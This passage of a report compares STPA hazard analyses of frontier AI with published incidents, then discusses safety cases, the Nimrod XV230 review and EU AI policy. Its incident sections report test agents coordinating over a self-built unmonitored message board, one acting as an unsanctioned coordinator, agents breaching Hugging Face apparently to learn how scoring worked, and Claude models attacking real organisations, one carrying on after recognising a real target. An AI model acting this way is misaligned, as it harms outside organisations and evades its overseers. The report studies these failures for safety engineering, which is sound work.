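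Two kinds of feedback had failed. Responders had seen the message board in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning had concentrated on coding work, not research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

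The other three incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran with a partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told each Claude model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In each incident, the model broke into a real organization's systems while trying to complete its exercise.

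The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal test model eventually worked out that its target was real and stopped.

In all three cases, Anthropic and Irregular had not properly checked before testing began that the tests were cut off from the internet. Anthropic also stopped the tests late, on July 23, although the earliest incident dated from April. The missing feedback was in the records of what the models were doing, and Anthropic says that monitoring these in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

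### How the published analyses compare

The comparison below is only an illustration. This report's author made it alone after reading the incident reports, and no one scored it independently. The author chose the incidents without a rule set in advance, from two companies that published detailed accounts. Three of the four incidents are from Anthropic and share a cause, so the four provide little more evidence than two would.

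Both STPAs cover agents that do research or write code for a company's staff, and Mylius explicitly excludes testing before deployment. A "no" in the table therefore marks something that would be missing if a company reused these analyses for its test environment, not a failure of STPA as a method.

Each cell gives the better match from the two papers, and "partly" means that a careful reader could dispute it.

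| Failure | Controller or channel in a control structure | Hazard | UCA | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's responders leave the test running after the June alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both companies stop their agents only after the breaches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI restarts its tests on July 7, before it has dealt with communication among agents | Partly: the team, but no restart command | Yes | No | No |
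| OpenAI's agents coordinate through their own message board | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic and Irregular start tests without confirming that they are isolated | Partly: Anthropic's staff, but no outside partner | Yes | Partly | No |
| Claude models attack real organizations | Partly: the agent, but not the organizations | Yes | Partly | Partly |

All six failures match a hazard, but only two clearly match a UCA and a loss scenario. Both of these concern stopping the agents.

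Carlucci and colleagues list as an unsafe control action (UCA) a safety team not stopping a dangerous agent, or stopping it too late. In one of their scenarios, a controller sees what the agent is doing but has too narrow an idea of what counts as a threat. That seems to fit the decision of June 27, and OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. However, the paper links 11 scenarios to this one UCA, including slow procedures, bad incentives, broken equipment and people who assume that someone else is responsible. Almost any explanation OpenAI might have given would therefore fit one of them.

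Mylius's scenario, in which competitive pressure delays a shutdown, fits the OpenAI incident less well. The team in the scenario already knows what the agent has attempted, whereas OpenAI says its responders did not yet know that the agents had attacked an outside company.

The stop command in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis may also have been too narrow. It lets the safety team stop one instance of the agent, whereas OpenAI had to stop hundreds at once. OpenAI is now developing a tool that halts all tests of a given kind.

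STPA's four types of unsafe control action (UCA) prompt the analyst to look for a shutdown that ends too soon, allowing the agent to restart, but neither paper lists one. Under wrong duration, Mylius lists only a shutdown that lasts too long. Carlucci and colleagues leave that column empty for all seven of their control actions. That would be reasonable if starting the agent were a separate command, but their table has no such command. An analyst could have found this UCA without knowing about the message board, by asking what must be true before a stopped agent runs again.

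Neither control structure has a link between agents that work in parallel. Carlucci and colleagues derived their UCAs from a diagram with a single agent. Yet their appendix includes a description of a typical AI company, written for their STECA, which says that companies recognise the risk of agents discovering unmonitored channels and of agents communicating to get around restrictions on each agent.

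Mylius comes closer with an unsafe control action (UCA) in which an agent hides notes in stored files so that it can remember things after the company resets its memory. He traces this partly to reviewers who overlook many small changes, and partly to designers who assume that the agent will use the files only for its work. The scenario would fairly describe OpenAI's message board if the notes were for other agents, so a safeguard against such notes might well have caught the message board too.

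METR found that one agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents had built a control structure, with commands and responsibilities, that nobody at OpenAI had designed. Even an analyst who included the agents' messages in the control diagram might have missed this by treating them as information rather than commands, because OpenAI had given no agent authority over another.

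Carlucci and colleagues place the system boundary around the developer, and none of the 14 entities that Mylius lists is a contractor. Irregular, the outside partner, therefore has no commands in either analysis and can have no UCAs. The nearest entry is a software engineer's failure to remove permissions that the agent's task does not require. The resulting constraint would cover unwanted internet access, but the engineer cannot remove access that both companies believe is absent. If the boundary included Irregular, an analyst could require it to confirm before each test that the environment is isolated, and require Anthropic to check.

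The organizations that the agents attacked are also missing, although they can supply feedback. Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests. The two companies then compared their findings, which helped OpenAI establish that its own agents were involved. Mylius suggests that a broader STPA could include regulators and incident reporting hubs, but does not include them in his own.

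Whether the last row, attacks on real targets, counts as a match depends on what the Claude models' task was. One of Carlucci and colleagues' UCAs is that the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task. A scorer could accept this as a match because nobody meant the exercise to include real companies, or reject it because the instructions set no limits on where to look and Anthropic says the models did what the test asked. The handbook's rule that a UCA's context must describe true conditions favours accepting it. The closest scenario is also a weak match, because its controller has correct information but interprets the task too broadly, whereas Anthropic had given its models false information about the internet.

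Neither the table nor either paper's published UCAs include the danger of assigning agents a task with no solution. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. An analyst could list "The testers assign a task that has no legitimate solution" as a UCA under "given", but only if the analysis treated assigning test tasks as a control action.

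The incidents illustrate about five of Carlucci and colleagues' 22 UCAs. The lack of incidents for the other 17 does not make them false predictions. Five of the 17 concern staff who interfere with an agent that is working normally, and companies have little reason to announce such interference.

### The effect of hindsight

Knowing the outcome probably made several of these matches look better than they are. It also affected the choice of rows, since someone else might have divided the same events into four failures or ten. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. This fairly summarizes OpenAI's own report, but an alert is much easier to recognize as a warning after the breach. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is by one of the independent investigators,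 who did not expect the attack despite being a specialist.

The incident accounts also come from people who knew the outcomes, and the accounts do not fully agree. OpenAI writes that its agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. The companies also classify their incidents differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls its agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, while Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure. A scorer looking for a matching cause might choose a different scenario depending on which account they read.

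METR's investigators could check OpenAI's account of the agents but not its account of the responders, because OpenAI's investigation was outside their scope. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew in June and early July therefore comes only from OpenAI. METR also had to rely on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of its analysis of the agents' records.

Hindsight makes one of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios look more predictive than it was. In the scenario, an agent that meets a restriction finds another path, which may defeat the safety controls. This resembles the Hugging Face breach, in which an agent exceeded the scope of its task. But in June, Carlucci and colleagues linked the scenario to only two UCAs. In one, an engineer changes permissions that were already appropriate, and in the other, the agent does not run commands that its task needs. An engineer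 who used the table in June to prevent agents from exceeding their scope would not have found this scenario listed as a cause.

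## What a safety case can claim on the strength of an STPA

When a company decides whether to deploy an AI agent, it does not yet have any failures to check its STPA against. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. In some industries, such as petrochemicals, operators must submit one to a regulator. If the argument relies on an STPA, the company has to state what the analysis established. It could claim that the analysis was complete, but that is the hardest claim to defend.

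### From the top claim to the evidence

In an appendix to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius describes an eight-step pattern for turning an STPA into a safety case. He uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, in which an argument breaks each claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. The table applies the eight steps to the refund system. Its last two columns show where the argument relies on a complete list, and which premise of the coverage claim that list depends on.

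| Step | Refund system | "These are all..." | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top claim | The refund system is safe to deploy for this retailer's returns | – | – |
| 2–3. Losses | The system prevents L-1 and L-2 | the losses that matter | 1 |
| 4. Hazards | Preventing H-1 prevents L-1 | the hazards that lead to the loss | 1 |
| 5. Control actions | The six commands, used safely, prevent H-1 and H-2 | the commands that affect the hazards | 2 |
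| 6. UCAs | The supervisor suspends the agent too late | the types of unsafe action, and the contexts | 3 and 4 |
| 7. Loss scenarios | Her screen does not show whether refunds are owed | the causes | 5 |
| 8. Evidence | The screen now compares refunds with returned goods | – | – |

Only premise 3, that the four types are exhaustive, has a proof. A reader who is 90 percent confident in each of the other four premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 66 percent confident that all four hold (0.9^4). That figure does not include any doubt about whether the safeguards in step 8 work.

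Mylius writes that the pattern can build confidence that no causes are missing from a safety case. It shows a reader where something could be missing, but none of the eight steps calls for evidence from the company that a list is complete.

The pattern itself also leaves out safe commands that are badly executed, because every loss scenario in step 7 has to explain an unsafe control action. If the agent correctly issues one refund and the payment system pays it twice, that scenario has no place in the argument. Adding a second branch under each control action for these cases can fix this.

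### Writing the assumptions down

*A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak, 2024) describes a related method that does require the safety case's author to state that each list is complete. The method uses Goal Structuring Notation, another way of drawing safety arguments, and arranges the case in six levels, from losses to safeguards. At the first level, the author must state the assumption that the analysts identified all relevant losses, and at the third, that they identified all the unsafe forms of a command. Each assumption links to an activity meant to justify it, such as a peer review.

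Ahlbrecht and colleagues demonstrate software that generates a safety case from STPA records, using a system that warns pilots of collisions as their example. For each assumption, the software records whether the planned activity would be good enough and, separately, whether anyone has carried it out. In the part of the case they show, they had accepted the planned activities for all 12 assumptions but carried out those for only eight. One of the remaining four was a review of whether they had found every reason the system might give no warning. The software marks activities that haven't been carried out as errors, so a reader can see that the argument is unfinished.

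This improves on an argument that leaves its assumptions unstated. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017), which presents an earlier pattern combining STPA with fault trees and FMEA, had already criticized the fact that authors often state assumptions without links to anything a reader can check. Peer review makes omissions less likely but still does not rule them out, and the software can check only what the records contain. If the retailer's analyst left out the model supplier, the safety case has no goal for model updates, so the software has no unfinished item to mark. Ahlbrecht and colleagues acknowledge that a generated safety case may rest on an incorrect or insufficient argument, and that automation may create false confidence.

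The amount of checking is also a problem. In the demonstration, the 12 assumptions belong to six goals, or two each. A small system with 20 control actions, 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios would have up to 422 goals above the level of safeguards (1 + 1 + 20 + 80 + 320) and, at the same rate, up to 844 assumptions. A reviewer with that many to check may start ticking them off without reading them.

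### Three completeness claims for the refund system

The retailer could describe the completeness of its STPA in three ways.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "We have found all the hazards" | A full list of the system's hazards to compare with, which nobody has | One missing hazard, such as the agent showing a customer's order record to a stranger |
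| "We have considered all the unsafe actions in this control structure" | The dated diagram, answers to all 24 questions, a reason for every "not applicable", and the variables and values behind each context | An unanswered question, or an unsafe context missing from the table, such as a bank that has already reversed the payment |
| "These people followed this process" | Names, relevant experience, dates, the procedure, the documents they used, and the reviewers' comments | A step that they skipped, or a reviewer who signed without reading |

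The top-level claim of the safety case seems to depend on the first claim. The retailer can support the first claim with a second team's analysis, a different method such as FMEA, and a record of past incidents, but a single counterexample would disprove it despite all that evidence.

The second claim covers only the control structure the analyst drew, so it still holds even though the model supplier is missing from that structure. This makes it easier to defend but less useful. The word "considered" is also ambiguous. The retailer may mean only that someone answered four questions about each of six commands. A reviewer can confirm that by checking that there are 24 answers, and the bank reversal doesn't contradict it. But if the retailer means that the answers include every unsafe context, the bank reversal shows that the claim is false. The retailer should state in the safety case which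 meaning it intends.

The third claim can be true even if the analysis is poor. A reader who infers from it that the refund system is safe also has to believe that a team like this one, following this process, usually finds the problems that matter. No study has measured this for a whole STPA, and the nearest experiments found only moderate agreement between analysts. Readers therefore have to judge the team, including whether its members know different parts of the system.

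The retailer can reasonably make the second claim in its narrow sense, together with the third. It must then address the hazards and causes it may have missed. A system can be "acceptably safe" despite these if they are unlikely or can do only limited damage. If the payment system caps payments at $5,000 a day, the retailer can argue that an unlisted cause of overpayment will cost at most $5,000 before the next morning's check. The retailer needs evidence that the cap works and that the agent cannot change it, but it doesn't need a complete list of causes. No similar cap helps a customer whose address a stranger has already read, so the retailer needs much better evidence about its list of hazards if its safety case includes L-3.

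### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, said in a later speech that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, 2013). The aircraft had a safety case, much of it prepared by the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

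According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork because the aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for one version of the safety case at more than £3 million, and says it gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety.

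The fire hazard around the hot pipe was on the list of hazards. Haddon-Cave identifies it as H73, one of those that BAE Systems had left both open and unclassified. Later accounts nonetheless tend to describe the failure as a missed danger. Human Factors 101 writes that the safety case did not identify the potential for a catastrophic fire, and London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describes it as missing the key dangers. A method that found more hazards would not have helped, because the people responsible did not finish assessing this one.

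The safety case is more than a decade older than the STPA handbook, so its failure is not evidence of how well STPA finds hazards, but it is relevant to the three claims. A Nimrod safety case could have truthfully claimed "We have found all the hazards" while leaving H73 open. The software of Ahlbrecht and colleagues would have marked H73 as unfinished, unless someone had changed the entry to clear the error. The third claim would have been false if it included careful review. The London Review of Books reports that the officer who signed off the safety case had failed to check it carefully.

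### Whether a documented process earns more confidence

Mylius argues that a company needs a systematic method to be very sure it has missed no significant risk. Expert workshops may cover everything, but it is difficult to verify that they did. He also thinks an STPA would give a company better information for its risk assessments even if it deploys a model without a high-assurance safety case.

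Critics of safety cases argue that poor ones have contributed to accidents by encouraging a box-ticking approach, and that there is little evidence that safety cases help regulators (Sujan, 2016). Leveson, who developed STPA, is one of the critics behind the second complaint, so a company that builds a safety case from an STPA is using her method to produce a kind of document she distrusts.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, takes Leveson to be suggesting that companies prefer safety cases for commercial reasons. He replies that safety cases make companies take much more responsibility for managing their risks, and that complying is neither cheap nor easy. His point about cost seems fair, but the Nimrod safety case was also expensive.

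A documented process makes errors easier to find, as its defenders say. A reviewer can see that the model supplier is missing from a control structure and ask why, which is harder with workshop notes. But this justifies more confidence only after a capable reviewer has looked for such errors and the retailer has fixed them. Before that, a full table of UCAs shows only that someone completed it. The Nimrod hazards were also easy to look up, but the sign-off went ahead despite the record of unfinished work.

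The format matters too. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety documents be succinct, easy to understand and light on paper, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. A generated safety case with 844 assumptions meets none of these criteria. The retailer could keep the full records for specialists and give its managers a few pages with the three or four assumptions most likely to be wrong, such as the assumption that the supplier will announce every update. Mylius, citing the Nimrod Review, writes that analysts can keep an STPA targeted and "action-focused", so that it feeds directly into the safety case and the company's safety framework.

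### What standards and AI policies ask for

Engineering standards name STPA. Ahlbrecht and colleagues cite a 2023 guide to recommended practice, J3187, from SAE International, which writes standards for vehicles and aircraft. In 2024, SAE was also working on a full STPA standard for all industries, J3307, and on guidance for civil aircraft. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on whether a road vehicle's intended functions are safe, includes STPA in an appendix. These documents mainly help with the third claim, since a reviewer can compare the analysts' work with a published procedure. A retailer cannot use them to determine whether its own list of hazards is complete.

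AI companies' safety frameworks were less specific when Mylius reviewed them in 2025. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI outlined how the companies analyse risk, and some mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. He found no systematic method of identifying hazards in any of them, although organizations should identify risks systematically under ISO 31000, an international risk management guideline. He recommends that each company publish its method. Companies revise these frameworks often, so some may have done so since. Researchers have recently sketched safety cases for frontier AI in the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, so a company could add STPA results to one without changing its format.

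*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments in the European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs must identify risks through "a structured process", write scenarios for each one, and analyse them with risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art. The commitments on identifying and analysing risks do not name STPA. They also require an estimate of how probable each harm is, which STPA does not provide, so a developer that chose STPA would need another method as well.

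The Code partly settles premise 1 for the developer. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks among five broad types, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights, and the quality of that part of the list again depends on the people who write it. The Code applies to developers of models, not to AI systems built on them. It could therefore cover the retailer's supplier, but the retailer would have to examine the refund system without it.

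Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that resembles a safety case in some respects. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, describe how the developer identified them, and state the developer's assumptions about how others will use the model. METR (2025) has published an example framework for a hypothetical developer. The framework draws mainly on the Code and has separate parts for identifying and analysing risks.

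The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For a justification that relies on an STPA, these would include a new tool, a new controller, a change in who can stop the model, and any incident whose hazard is not on the analysis's list.
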